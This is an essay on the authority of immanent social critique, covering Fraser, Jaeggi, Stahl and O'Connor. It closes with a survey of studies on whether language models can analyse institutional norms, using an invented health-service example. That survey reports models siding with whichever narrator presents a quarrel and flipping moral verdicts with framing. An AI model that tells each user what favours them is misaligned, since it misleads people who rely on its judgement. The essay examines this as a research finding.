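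She would also have to separate the effects of capitalism from those of feminism. Dollars & Sense's *The Shrinking Cushion of Unpaid Care* notes that, over the last 150 years, resistance to patriarchal power has motivated efforts to reduce women's specialisation in unpaid care. If women do less of this work because they no longer have to, the change is at least partly a success.

Nancy Fraser's argument risks becoming impossible to test if she treats every calm period as a sign that the contradiction is being managed and every crisis as a sign that it has surfaced. She could avoid this by saying what would prove her wrong, such as a capitalist country that supported its carers well for several generations without passing the work to poorer women at home or abroad. Sweden has come closer than most, with long paid parental leave and subsidised nurseries, but its birth rate has fallen to a record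 low.

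## What gives the critic's new norm its authority?

Suppose a critic has shown that a labour market which promises everyone a place in society will always leave some people without one. She proposes a new norm, under which people earn their place by contributing to other people's lives, whether or not they are paid for it. All her evidence concerns what the old norm does, so a minister could accept it and still ask why the country ought to adopt her norm rather than drop the promise and leave unemployed people to look after themselves.

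Rachel Fraser argues in *The Limits of Immanent Critique* that the critic can't answer him and remain an immanent critic.

### What an answer would have to do

According to Fraser, anyone who criticises a society by appealing to a principle faces three challenges. One of them, the *normative authority* challenge, is to explain what makes some principles binding when others aren't. She takes an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a rule of etiquette that requires people to answer a formal third-person invitation in the third person. A guest who writes back "I'd love to come" has broken the rule but done nothing wrong.

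The *epistemic authority* challenge concerns why the critic thinks her own principles are among the binding ones. They may seem obvious to her only because they suit people of her class. The *practical authority* challenge concerns whether the people she addresses will treat her principle as a reason to act.

Analytic philosophers such as Rawls usually answer the normative challenge in one of two ways. Moral realists say that some principles of justice are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Contractualists say that a principle binds people if reasonable people would agree to it under suitable conditions, for instance without knowing whether they will be rich or poor. Immanent critics distrust moral realists because realists don't explain how they came to know the true principles. Their objection to contractualists goes back to Hegel, who thought the procedure circular. Before a philosopher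 can work out what people would agree to, she has to decide whether they should know things like their own religion or how talented they are, and she can hardly decide that without already having views about what is fair.

Most analytic philosophers don't try to meet the practical challenge, at least for existing societies. Rawls wanted a theory that could motivate reasonable citizens in an ideally just society, while immanent critics want to motivate the people around them.

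Their own answer to the normative challenge, in Jaeggi's version, concerns where the new norm comes from. The critic finds it by working out why the old norm failed, and it binds people because it solves a problem that their particular society has. Fraser sets three requirements that such an answer has to meet together:

- **No external standards.** The critic's account of why her norm is binding has to depend on historically specific features of the society she criticises.
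- **Normative significance.** She has to show that things ought to be different. It is not enough to show that a norm is a historical accident, or that a supposedly neutral practice serves an elite.
- **Sociality.** Her target has to be a complex social system, such as capitalism, and not just the individuals in it.

The ban on external standards still allows the critic to propose a norm that nobody in her society has ever held, provided that the norm's authority depends on that society's history. Fraser points out that even Rawls came close to meeting this condition in his later work, where he presented his theory as a solution to the problem of how people with deeply different beliefs can cooperate, a problem he thought arose only after the Reformation.

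### Can a society be irrational?

The quickest way to meet all three requirements would be to say that contradictions are bad in themselves. Fraser tests this idea with the example of John, whose rule for revising his beliefs makes him too nervous to apply it. John aims to follow the rule while destroying his ability to follow it, which is irrational by anyone's standards. If a society with self-undermining norms is in the same position, a critic can fault it without appealing to any principle of justice.

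But John adopted his rule because he wanted to follow it. A society usually comes to live under a norm without anyone having decided on it, and saying that capitalism "aims" to accumulate capital sounds like a metaphor. The critic could make it literal by defining a system's aim as whatever the system produces when it is working normally. Fraser objects that a car engine normally produces heat and also contains a cooling system that keeps the heat down, yet nobody thinks the engine is incoherent. The definition would also undermine the case against the labour market. If a labour market normally leaves some people without a place, then by this definition it never aimed to give everyone one.

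Even if societies did have aims, it would not follow that they ought to be coherent. Fraser argues for this with two cases from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In one, a government asks three experts for advice on global warming. The experts judge whether carbon emissions are above a certain threshold, whether emissions above that threshold would raise the global temperature by at least 1.5°C within three decades, and whether the temperature will in fact rise by that much. The panel adopts the majority view on each question.

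| | Emissions are above the threshold | If they are, the temperature will rise by 1.5°C | The temperature will rise by 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | True | True | True |
| Expert 2 | True | False | False |
| Expert 3 | False | True | False |
| Panel | True | True | False |

Each expert is consistent. Expert 2, for example, thinks emissions are high but doubts they will do so much damage. But the panel accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Fraser thinks the panel ought not to hold this combination of beliefs, even though no member has made a mistake in reasoning.

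In the other case, a pollster puts the same questions to members of the public and again finds that each person is consistent but the majority answers contradict each other. Fraser sees nothing wrong with this. She says the difference is that the experts form a group agent, because they share a project and each intends to do a part in it. The people in the poll share no project and may never have heard of one another. She concludes that only agents have to be coherent. A capitalist economy, with its millions of shoppers, bakers and bankers pursuing their own ends, looks to her more like an ecosystem than a club or a corporation.

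She relies on intuitions about two cases, and admits she has no conclusive argument that large social systems aren't agents. But the intuitions are easy to defend. The panel has to submit one report, and a government will act on it. The panel can also repair its view, for instance by voting only on the premises and accepting whatever follows. It would then forecast warming that two of its three members don't expect, which is odd but consistent. Nobody could ask the people in the poll to do this, because they have no joint view to repair.

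The same test suggests that Fraser's argument leaves many targets open to the charge of incoherence. A university seems to be an agent in the relevant sense, because it has committees that can notice a conflict between its admission rules and correct it. So does a government that promises work for everyone while deliberately keeping some people unemployed to control inflation. But Jaeggi and Nancy Fraser want to criticise a whole society organised around paid work, or capitalism as such, and no committee is in charge of those.

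Fraser doubts that a critic can fault these systems through the people in them, because the poll shows that a group can be inconsistent even when every member is consistent. Such a critic would argue that citizens absorb their society's norms, so contradictory norms perhaps produce incoherent citizens, and incoherence is certainly a fault in a person. But in the labour market, for example, an employer who hires only profitable workers and a young man who wants a job to become independent can both be coherent, and the young man can still end up without a job. Hegel and Marx themselves thought that modern societies work in ways their members are not aware of.

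Alternatively, the critic could insist that societies must be agents, because otherwise nobody could hold them responsible for things like climate change. Fraser answers with the example of a remote mountain where walkers who seldom meet have gradually worn away the paths. None of them made a noticeable difference alone. She thinks they are together responsible for the damage, though it would be silly to call them an agent.

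Hegel could have accepted that a society has something like a mind, since he thought of social life as "objective spirit", which doesn't depend on any individual's awareness. A present-day critic who followed him would lose practical authority. To convince the workers in a closing mill that something was wrong with their society, she would first have to persuade them of a theory of social minds that most philosophers reject.

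### Blaming the consequences

Most people who object to unemployment care about its effects, not about whether it makes society incoherent. The critic can agree and say that contradictions are bad because of their effects. Fraser considers two. One is instability, since a society that wears out the families and communities it relies on may eventually break down. The other is frustrated expectations, as when a society teaches people to expect a place through work and can't give it to them. Frustrated expectations don't always lead to instability, because a government can keep disappointed people quiet with money and counselling.

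Fraser thinks this critic faces a dilemma. If she doesn't claim that societies *ought* to be stable, then calling a society unstable is no criticism of it. If she does, she is appealing to a principle, and has to explain why it is binding and how she knows that it is. "Societies ought to be stable" also seems to be the sort of general principle that immanent critics wanted to do without.

It also appears to be false. The French colony of Saint-Domingue became extremely unstable in 1791, when enslaved people rose against the planters, and few people today wish it had been more stable. The principle about expectations is more attractive, but a society could satisfy it by raising poor children to expect nothing. To rule that out, the critic has to say that some expectations deserve to be met.

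On Adorno's view, a critic can know that a particular thing is wrong without knowing any general rule. He thought that sentences like "One ought not to torture" are true as reactions to reports that torture is taking place, and that they go wrong when philosophers try to derive them from something else. Fraser replies that a judgement about a single case also needs authority. For example, the etiquette judgement "She should have answered that invitation in the third person" states no general rule, and it still gives no one a reason to do anything.

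Her reply shows that particular judgements can lack authority, but not that a critic must have a theory of authority before she may trust any of them. Someone who sees a man being tortured knows that it is wrong, and would still know it if every philosophical explanation failed. But this helps the critic most in clear cases like torture, where she needs the least help. People of good will can look at the same unemployed welder and disagree about whether anyone has wronged him, and looking again will not settle their disagreement.

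### Stahl's appeal to mutual recognition

Stahl looks for the authority of norms in people's commitments. He argues that a community committed to a norm has at least some reason to follow it when there is no reason not to. Since history determines which norms a community is committed to, the critic would need no external standard.

This argument rests on a theory of how norms can exist in a practice. Procyshyn (2026), in the book review *Titus Stahl, Immanent Critique*, explains that Stahl starts from a puzzle about rules that the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous. Suppose a man has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. All his answers fit the rule of addition, but they also fit a rule that agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives the answer 5. Nothing he has done so far shows which rule he was following.

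Critics of a practice have the same problem. For example, a firm might always have promoted its longest-serving clerk, who has always been a man. The record fits both a norm of seniority and a norm of promoting men. When a woman becomes the longest-serving clerk and the firm passes her over, she says it has violated its own norm, and her manager denies it.

Stahl's solution relies on collective intentionality, the philosophical term for attitudes that people hold together, as a "we". People share a rule when they recognise one another as members of the same practice and give one another the standing to judge whether someone has followed it. To find the norm, a critic looks at how people hold each other to account. If the clerk's colleagues treat her complaint as one that the firm has to answer, this is evidence that seniority was the norm, even if nobody had ever said so. Procyshyn thinks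 Stahl has shown conclusively that critics who rely on norms in practices can't avoid the rule-following problem. He finds Stahl's response to the problem cogent, but still has doubts about what "immanent normativity" means.

The theory explains well how a norm can exist when nobody professes it, but it is much less convincing on why anyone ought to follow such a norm. Gentlemen in the early American republic recognised each other as entitled to demand a duel and to call anyone who refused one a coward. The night before his duel with Aaron Burr in 1804, Alexander Hamilton wrote that duelling was against his moral and religious principles, but that he would lose his usefulness in public life if he declined. He went, and Burr killed him. The threat to his career gave Hamilton a reason to go, but it is hard to believe that the code of honour gave him a further one.

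Fraser raises the same difficulty using the example of the community whose norm is to punish women who have sex before marriage. Stahl accepts that its members have a reason to follow their norm, but a very weak one that moral reasons easily outweigh. Fraser objects that he is now using the kind of moral reasons that immanent critics were supposed to replace, which reduces immanent critique to an "easily overruled sidekick" of ordinary moral philosophy. She also denies that the members have even a weak reason. As the case of the man with the odd socks showed, being committed to a standard only rules out violating it while still holding it. If Stahl says that societies, unlike that man, usually have good grounds for their norms, then the norms get their authority from those grounds, and he has to explain what gives the grounds their authority.

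Stahl could answer the complaint about moral reasons by saying that moral norms, too, exist through mutual recognition. A community that punishes these women may also recognise everyone's standing to object to cruelty. But then the community has two recognised norms that conflict, and Stahl would still have to explain why the norm against cruelty outweighs the other. Recognition can't explain this, because people recognise both norms.

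Recognition can also be part of what needs criticising. Building on Honneth's work, Casuso argues in *Countering the Pathologies of Recognition* that recognition helps people realise themselves but also helps to maintain the existing order, and that these effects are often difficult to separate. When a village admires a mother for never thinking of herself, she gains real respect, but also a reason to keep doing everybody's washing. A critic who relied only on what the villagers recognise would encourage her to continue.

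Stahl has a further idea that may help, which Procyshyn describes as "immanent metacritique". The critic examines how people's values became norms and what keeps those norms in place. People can hold the right values even though they couldn't rationally accept the process that turned those values into rules. For example, the villagers may be right to value devotion to others but wrong to have let custom, which nobody may question, decide that only mothers owe it. The critic can use this to object to a norm that everyone recognises. But she then needs a standard for what people can rationally accept, and the minister can ask where that standard gets its authority.

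### Rules that make a practice what it is

Perhaps some norms bind people because of what they are doing. Part of playing chess is being subject to the norm that one should try to checkmate the opponent's king. Philosophers call such a norm *constitutive* of chess, whereas a norm of politeness to one's opponent regulates how people play it. People can break a constitutive norm and still take part in the practice. If a constitutive norm of assertion is that people should assert only what they know, liars break that norm but still make assertions.

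Constitutive norms seem hard to dismiss. A builder can't sensibly say, "I know it's a house, but why should I care whether it keeps the rain out?" Jaeggi's critic relies on such norms when she argues that a labour market without the promise of a place in society for people would be a different practice.

Jaeggi (2025), in *How to Derive Ought from Is*, takes up this idea with examples from everyday protest. When US immigration agents threw parents to the ground in front of their families, witnesses shouted that there were children there. Everyone understood this statement of fact as a reason to stop. Similarly, people say that a doctor who orders needless scans for the money isn't really a doctor. Jaeggi follows Hegel in saying that such a thing fails to correspond to its *concept*. A city that has lost its public spaces is still a city, but a deficient one.

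She then asks, as the minister did, why we shouldn't give up the concept if a city doesn't match it. She rejects the answer that people have agreed on what a city should be, because such an agreement would be a mere demand, cut off from how people actually live. She also rejects the answer that cities have always had public spaces, because this only describes what cities used to be like. In her view, the concept of a city contains what people have learned from dealing with a problem and the level of solution they came to expect. A city without public spaces falls below that level. The problem it was supposed to solve remains, and people eventually find the place uninhabitable.

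The philosopher David Enoch objects to attempts to derive authority from constitutive norms. He originally raised the objection against Christine Korsgaard, who derives moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. Enoch asked why anyone should care about being an agent when they could be a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without the requirements. Fraser explains the point with an imaginary game called shmess, which is exactly like chess except that the players try to get *themselves* checkmated. If someone finds herself at a chessboard with no reason to play chess rather than shmess, and she tries to lose, she is playing chess badly but does nothing wrong, because she has no reason to play it well.

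Enoch makes the same point about toasters. A shopper who wants a toaster as a paperweight has no reason to buy the one that makes better toast. The standards for a good toaster matter only to people who already have a reason to want one for making toast. If a critic says that stability is a constitutive norm of societies, Fraser replies that people still need a reason to live in a society rather than a "shmociety", which lacks that norm. If that reason is another constitutive norm, the same question arises about it. If it isn't, the authority comes from something other than constitutive norms.

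The minister can use the idea of a shmociety. If he is told that a labour market must give people a place in society because that is part of what a labour market is, he can reply that he would rather have a hiring exchange, which matches staff to vacancies and has no such requirement. Jaeggi partly accepts the point. Fraser quotes a passage from Jaeggi's book saying that a norm justified by its function is valid only once people have settled what the whole practice is good for. In her lecture, Jaeggi also says that being a doctor differs from being a good piece of stone because it makes sense to say that it is good that there are doctors. It is good because people fall ill and suffer, which would matter even if nobody had ever thought of medicine.

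A defender of constitutive norms can reply that people can leave a chess club but not a society. Jaeggi observes that we often find ourselves in social roles whether we like it or not. Fraser answers that being unable to leave a practice does nothing to make its norms binding, and gives an example from Margaret Atwood's novel *The Handmaid's Tale* (1985), in which the state of Gilead forces fertile women to bear children for powerful men. The Handmaid's role requires her to submit to sex with her master, and she can't leave it. She wouldn't be wrong to resist, even if it may be prudent to submit.

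Another reply is that some constitutive norms bind people without any outside reason. It may be part of friendship that people ought to have friends, in which case friendship supplies its own reason for taking part. Fraser objects that the norms of a Handmaid plainly aren't like that, so the critic has to know which constitutive norms are, and has no better way of finding out than the moral realist does. Fraser also argues that if people ought to have friends, this is just as true of a hermit who has never had one. The norm would then bind people whether or not they take part in the practice, so it wouldn't get its authority from the practice.

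Jaeggi's focus on problems puts her in a better position than someone who relies on roles alone. A chess player who puts away the board leaves no problem behind, but if a city fences off its squares, strangers still have to live together, and if the minister replaces the labour market with a hiring exchange, people without work still need some standing among their neighbours. He can change the practice, but he can't make the problem disappear by redefining it. He can still argue that earlier generations expected too much and that the country should now settle for less. Jaeggi then has to show that the earlier expectations were an achievement, and for that she needs her account of learning processes, which is open to the doubts already raised.

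Gilead is a hard case for Jaeggi's view because in the novel it too responds to a real problem, a collapse in the number of healthy births. Jaeggi would surely say that forcing women to bear children doesn't solve this problem, because it creates a far worse one for the women. That is right, but only because those women matter as much as anyone else. Gilead's rulers deny that they do, and the collapse in births doesn't prove the rulers wrong.

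*Practical Understanding, Rationality, and Social Critique*, a forthcoming Kantian essay, looks for a constitutive norm that holds for every social practice. It proposes that practices can succeed only if they give their participants a kind of shared understanding of what they are doing. This norm would count against Gilead, which forbids most women to read, but less against duelling, where everyone involved understood the practice well. A norm that general may be inescapable and still leave much undecided. It also violates Fraser's ban on external standards, because its authority would be the same in every society, though this matters only to critics who accept the ban.

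Other philosophers are still working on these foundations. Livia von Samson published *Is Immanent Critique Possible?* in the *European Journal of Philosophy* in 2025. She had been giving talks under that title since September 2022, some months before Fraser presented her own argument in London. One of the talks was at a 2024 event in Berlin on constitutivism, which derives norms from what an activity is. Jaeggi and Fraser supervise her doctoral thesis, which argues that society should organise care work collectively to dissolve a social order built around the family.

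A critique of the family would soon raise the question of authority. A critic might show that families can't provide all the care people expect of them, and that they fail most often where parents are poor. These findings support collective care if children ought to be well cared for whoever their parents are. Somebody who thinks parents should do what they can, and that nobody owes children anything more, can accept all of them and still leave the family as it is. To change his mind, the critic needs a reason for thinking children have a claim on people other than their parents.

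### O'Connor's appeal to practical interests

In *The Mechanics of Critique*, Michael O'Connor answers Fraser directly. He agrees that critics shouldn't treat societies as irrational agents, and argues that they don't need to. In his view, a critique gets its force from the practical interests of people living in a particular social system at a particular time.

This answers the argument about incoherence well. An engineer who calls a bridge unsafe isn't accusing it of irrationality, and her warning matters because people have to cross the bridge. Similarly, a critic can say that a labour market has a serious fault without treating it as a person, if the fault damages the lives of people who depend on it. She is still criticising a social system, and the system is still what has to change.

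O'Connor also disputes Fraser's picture of critics as choosing a principle and measuring society against it. He describes critique as aptly applying normatively charged terms to social realities, to change how people see a system so that the diagnosis connects with action. An American case fits this description closely. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a senior physicist kept groping her, and the state refused her unemployment benefits on the ground that she had resigned for personal reasons. In 1975, a group of women trying to help her looked for a name for what had happened to them all. They settled on "sexual harassment" without first proving a principle about the workplace. Many women who heard the term recognised something they had put up with for years as flirting or bad luck, and could now make a complaint about it.

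The term still had to be apt, and the physicist would have said that it wasn't. It was apt partly because the women had an interest in keeping their jobs without being groped. But people have conflicting interests. Managers who liked the old arrangements had an interest in continuing to call the behavior flirting, and some people gain from unemployment. The critic has to say why the interests of the women, or of the unemployed, should prevail. A good answer is that they have more at stake, but this assumes that everyone's interests count and that larger interests count for more.

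Does this assumption bring back an external standard? O'Connor treats the problem of external standards as one about what *grounds* a criticism. "People should repay what they borrow" may be true everywhere, but a woman owes her neighbour £50 because she borrowed it on Tuesday. Similarly, a general principle about interests might hold in every society, while a particular system's faults depend on what its members need and how it fails them. The general principle would still be external in Fraser's sense, so a weaker version of her argument still holds. But few people would reject the principle outright, and it is much easier to defend than a complete theory of justice.

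O'Connor's approach works best when the critic is speaking to the people who suffer. The women at Cornell had a reason to act without needing an argument that their interests mattered. The approach works less well against people who benefit from the system, since they may have no interest in seeing it differently. If the critic thinks they *ought* to, she needs a moral claim about how they should treat others.

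### Keeping the diagnosis

Fraser ends by sketching some fallback positions for immanent critics. They could only evaluate, without telling anyone what to do, as when someone calls a knife blunt or an assassin a bad shot. But an assassin who learns that she is a bad shot still doesn't know whether to take shooting lessons, because she may have good reason to give up assassination. Critics could also turn immanent critique into an empirical method for predicting and explaining crises. This would be useful, but a central bank or a dictator could use it as easily as a reformer. Or they could relax the ban on external standards, though Fraser worries that relaxing it too far would leave nothing distinctive about the tradition.

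Fraser thinks the most promising retreat is to keep the technique of diagnosing practical contradictions but make no claim about where its authority comes from. Critics could then take their moral premises from any source. She says this is significantly less than immanent critics have traditionally hoped for, and that she doesn't know what should replace those hopes.

The reduction may be less of a loss than it seems. In the labour market case, the critic would tell the minister that being shut out of the life around them does people great harm, and that a country shouldn't do this to its members when it could avoid it. She would not have learned this by studying contradictions, and it would be true even in a country that had never promised anyone a place. Her diagnosis would still matter, because no principle of justice can show by itself that retraining schemes and appeals to employers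 will go on failing. She would tell the minister that they will fail because the trouble comes from making a wage the only way to belong.

She also takes on the external critic's difficulties. Fraser accepts that the normative challenge is hard for everybody, but she objects that immanent critics have given up realism and contractualism, the two main tools for meeting it. Critics who take up those tools again have no guarantee that they will work. But the premise about exclusion is modest, and many people in the minister's country already believe it, including most of those who have been out of work. So it has some of the practical authority that immanent critics have always wanted, although its truth doesn't depend on those people believing it.

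Her diagnosis still doesn't determine the new norm. Once the minister grants that exclusion is a harm, he could recognise unpaid care as a contribution, as she proposes, or he could decide that people belong whether or not they contribute. To justify preferring her proposal, she has to explain why a person should need to contribute at all, and how the country would justify that requirement to somebody too ill to meet it.

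## Can AI systems do the analysis that each kind of critique requires?

The critic who argues with the minister has to read laws, check figures, work out their causes and defend a proposal. An AI system could attempt all of this, and the obvious candidate is a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to answer questions in writing. It is an AI critic if it tells people that a norm or practice of their society is mistaken and explains why. Whether it can do the analysis well is a separate question from whether anyone has reason to listen to it.

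The two kinds of critique involve five tasks: stating the norm that people accept, establishing what they do, finding the mismatch, explaining whether the norm causes it, and proposing a better norm. Jaeggi's critic needs all five, while an internal critic mainly needs the first three. Explanation still matters to the internal critic, because she assumes that people could remove the mismatch by following the norm better, and she may be wrong.

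### Stating the norm

A hypothetical national health service promises care according to need. When a patient needs a new hip, a doctor gives her a score from 0 to 100, based partly on an examination and partly on what she says about her pain and daily life. The rules require hospitals to operate on the highest-scoring patients first.

An AI critic would first have to say what the service has promised, and the service's documents may conflict. Suppose a later charter guarantees everyone an operation within 26 weeks. A hospital has one free slot, on Friday. One patient has a score of 85 and joined the list on Monday. Another has a score of 40 and will have waited 26 weeks on Saturday. The hospital can't both treat the patient with the higher score first and keep the guarantee.

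*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) gives an exact definition of such conflicts. The paper deals with written specifications of how an AI model should behave, but the definition fits other sets of rules. Rules i and j are inconsistent if they have the same authority and there is a possible situation s in which both apply but no behaviour could satisfy both:

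∃s: Aᵢ = Aⱼ ∧ Pᵢ(s) ∧ Pⱼ(s) ∧ UNSAT(Qᵢ(s), Qⱼ(s))

Here A is a rule's authority, P is the condition under which it applies, Q is what it requires, and UNSAT means that nothing satisfies both requirements. The Friday slot meets this definition if the charter has the same authority as the law. If the law ranks higher, the hospital knows to follow it. In the paper, a language model checks whether rules meet this definition, a narrower task than looking for anything that seems wrong. One conflict it found arises when a user supplies faulty code, because a model can't both preserve the user's input and return code that runs.

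A service with 200 rules has 19,900 pairs to check for conflicts, and a critic that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about 200 false alarms. Comparing only rules that look similar would shorten the list, but *Policy Central* (2026), which describes a system for finding conflicts in police manuals, warns that conflicting rules need not look similar. The system therefore runs a check that takes little computation on every section, and a more intensive one on sections that look suspicious. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Xie and Du in which current models failed to detect conflicts across clinical guidelines, which are much closer to a health service's documents than police manuals are.

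Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, measured how often models catch planted contradictions. They altered more than 7,500 real contracts, for instance by removing a necessary clause or making two sections incompatible, and tested four models. On contracts from one of their two collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more than 90% of the flawed ones, but slightly over half of its alarms were false. GPT-4o-mini caught only about half of the flawed contracts. Both are small models that newer ones have long overtaken, so the figures probably understate what an AI critic could do now.

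Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than those lawyers and officials make by accident. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) reports a test on ten real privacy policies. Two language models found valid contradictions that specialised programs had missed, but even in the best set-up only 26.3% of the reported contradictions were valid. Nobody had a complete list of the contradictions in the policies, so the test couldn't measure how many the models missed.

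A list on which three in four entries are wrong can still save time, because a lawyer can check it faster than she can read everything herself. So models can already help state an institution's written norms. But staff may not accept the promises in its charter, so a critic would also want to know, for example, whether nurses protest when a surgeon moves a friend up the waiting list. None of these experiments tests whether a model can find a norm in how people hold one another to account, which is where Stahl tells critics to look. A model could search complaints and the minutes of meetings, but it would miss reactions that nobody recorded, such as disapproving looks.

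### Establishing the conduct

Suppose the service publishes some figures for its hip patients.

| Invented figures | Richest fifth of districts | Poorest fifth of districts |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 14 weeks | 23 weeks |
| Average wait for patients who score 60 | 16 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Average score | 66 | 49 |
| Patients who can't walk 100 metres | 41% | 47% |

The critic has to ask for the right comparison and notice who is missing from it. Patients with the same score wait almost equally long, so the hospitals are following the rule, but a critic who saw only the average waits would accuse them of favouring the rich. The problem arises earlier, when doctors give lower scores to patients from poor districts, even though slightly more of these patients can't walk 100 metres. The table also leaves out people who never saw a doctor about their hip.

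Tests of moral ability often don't require models to find the relevant facts themselves. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing tests for highlighting those facts in advance and for neglecting cases where information is missing. A model could do well on such a test and still fail to check how far the patients can walk.

*Solving versus Verifying* (2026) describes how six recent models handled tax cases after researchers removed a required fact or added one that contradicted another. When a fact was missing, the models declined to answer, or at least almost never gave the answer to the complete case. When facts conflicted, the strongest models gave the answer to the original case without any warning, but they reported the conflict when asked to verify the facts instead of solving the case. Adding one verification step before the calculation led all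 six models to abstain more often on contradictory cases and reduced accuracy only slightly on sound ones.

This would matter for hospital records, because a model may calculate the average wait even if some records date an operation before the referral, unless someone first asks it whether the dates make sense. But a tax case comes with the facts the model has to use, whereas the critic of a health service must decide which facts to collect. None of these experiments gave a model an institution's raw records and asked what the institution had done, so they are only indirect evidence about this task.

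### Finding the mismatch

Whether the service has broken its promise depends on what the promise means. If it means that hospitals treat patients with the highest scores first, the service has nearly kept it. If it means that the people who most need care get it first, the service has broken it, because the scores understate the needs of poorer patients. The second reading seems better, since the scores matter only as a measure of need, but a minister could defend the first.

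*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) describes a similar comparison, using a language model to set Greek parliamentary speech against the laws that parliament passed. The model is expected to make some mistakes, such as reading stock legal phrases as vague or classifying a provision that merely delays a law's start as a contradiction. Experts have not yet checked how often this happens. In the health service, a model might similarly mistake a transitional period for a broken promise. Even a perfect result would not show whether officials obeyed the law, because the comparison covers only speeches and legal texts.

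The critic's verdict also shouldn't depend on irrelevant features of the question, such as who asks it. Suppose a hospital manager and a patient who has waited 31 weeks give a model the same facts about waiting times. If the model calls the service fair when answering the manager and unfair when answering the patient, neither answer is much evidence of whether the service is fair.

Ordinary rewording seems to be a small problem for recent models. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made clinical decisions where values conflicted. The researchers wrote several versions of each phrase that expressed a value, changing between a fifth and all of its words. On average, the models departed from their usual choice in fewer than 9% of trials, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% rate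 at which they changed their answer when the question was identical.

Changing who tells the story has a larger effect. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave versions of everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum to four models released by 2025 and collected 129,156 judgements. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes but flipped when the point of view changed. Not every flip is a mistake, because the way somebody tells a story can reveal something about the situation. But the instability was concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, where people are most likely to want another opinion.

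According to *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a model's moral stance can also depend on whether a question is worded positively or negatively, even when the model looks stable under paraphrase. A careful user would therefore ask both whether the hospitals should keep the scoring system and whether they should not.

Developers could train models to be more consistent, but this may not improve their judgements. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model using rewards that the model gave to its own moral arguments. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of difficult cases, down from 14.3%. But when the model was given each side's account of a quarrel in turn, it still sided with both narrators in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training.

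Showing the untrained model four examples worked better, provided that the researchers chose them for the purpose.

| | Verdict changed with the order of options | Model agreed with both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.3% | 45.3% |
| After training | 6.6% | 44.0% |
| Untrained, with four chosen examples | 2.1% | 26.8% |
| Untrained, with four random examples | 4.3% | 48.8% |

The random examples made the model more decisive but no less likely to agree with whoever was speaking. This is a bad combination in a critic, because the manager and the patient would each get a firm answer in their own favour.

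Even on easy questions, models are less reliable than their scores on a single try suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Most of the wrong answers involved images, so a critic that reads only text would probably do better. But a critic of a health service makes many judgements. If it made 40, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, it would get all 40 right less than a third of the time.

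A user can catch much of this instability by asking several times, in the manager's voice as well as the patient's, and distrusting verdicts that change. With this check, models are useful for suggesting possible mismatches. But a stable verdict can still be wrong, just as Alexander Stephens didn't improve the Confederacy by making its principles fit its conduct.

It is harder to say what would show that. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, objects that existing tests focus mainly on whether models can match human judgements. That standard suits a critic poorly, because a critic may have to tell people that their usual verdict is wrong. A 2026 paper in *Nature*, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, proposes testing whether a model gives appropriate answers *because of* morally relevant considerations. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where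 one of the researchers works, reports that they consider this critical before anyone relies on a model to allocate organ transplants, for example. A model that had only learned that articles tend to call unequal waiting times unfair would be right about the hip patients but wrong about a district where people wait less because their illnesses are more urgent.

### Explaining the mismatch

Suppose everyone agrees that poorer patients' scores are too low. An internal critic might say this is because doctors in poor districts have only eight minutes per patient and write down too little. If that is the cause, the service could keep its promise by hiring more doctors there.

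An immanent critic might blame the promise to allocate operations by need, because patients then gain from showing how much they need one. Those with money and education find out which answers raise the score, pay a physiotherapist for a supporting letter and ask for another assessment if the result disappoints them. The more faithfully hospitals follow the scores, the more this preparation helps. Care then goes to people who are good at demonstrating need, although nobody has broken a rule.

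Suppose, to extend the invented example, that the gap between rich and poor districts was five weeks before scoring began, then rose to nine in the regions that introduced scoring and stayed at five elsewhere. This would suggest that scoring widened the gap. It wouldn't show that every way of allocating care by need must do so, since some measures, such as a walking test, are harder to rehearse for than describing one's pain. To show that the norm undermines itself, the critic would have to argue that any workable measure of need rewards people who are good at displaying it.

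A model that is very good at finding conflicts between written rules could miss this contradiction completely. The hospitals can follow every rule every day, so no situation meets the definition of an inconsistency. The contradiction appears only in how people respond to the rules over several years. Success on contracts and police manuals is therefore better evidence that a model can assist an internal critic than that it can find what Jaeggi calls a practical contradiction.

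Tests of causal reasoning don't necessarily fill the gap. Only eight of the 544 questions that Kelly and colleagues used concern cause and effect, and those eight are elementary. The critic of the health service has the harder task of thinking to compare regions that introduced scoring with regions that didn't. It also can't run an experiment, so it has to rely on the historical record.

Models can at least spot some bad explanations. In *Opus 4.7 is capable of utterly devastating theoretical critique*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 a large part of three book manuscripts about AI and asking it to criticise them. He had argued that chatbots can now help people to reflect, but that commercial pressure will soon spoil them. Its critique was that he could explain any chatbot that behaved badly as already spoilt and any that behaved well as not yet spoilt, so no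 evidence could count against his argument. Nancy Fraser's argument about capitalism and care may have a similar flaw.

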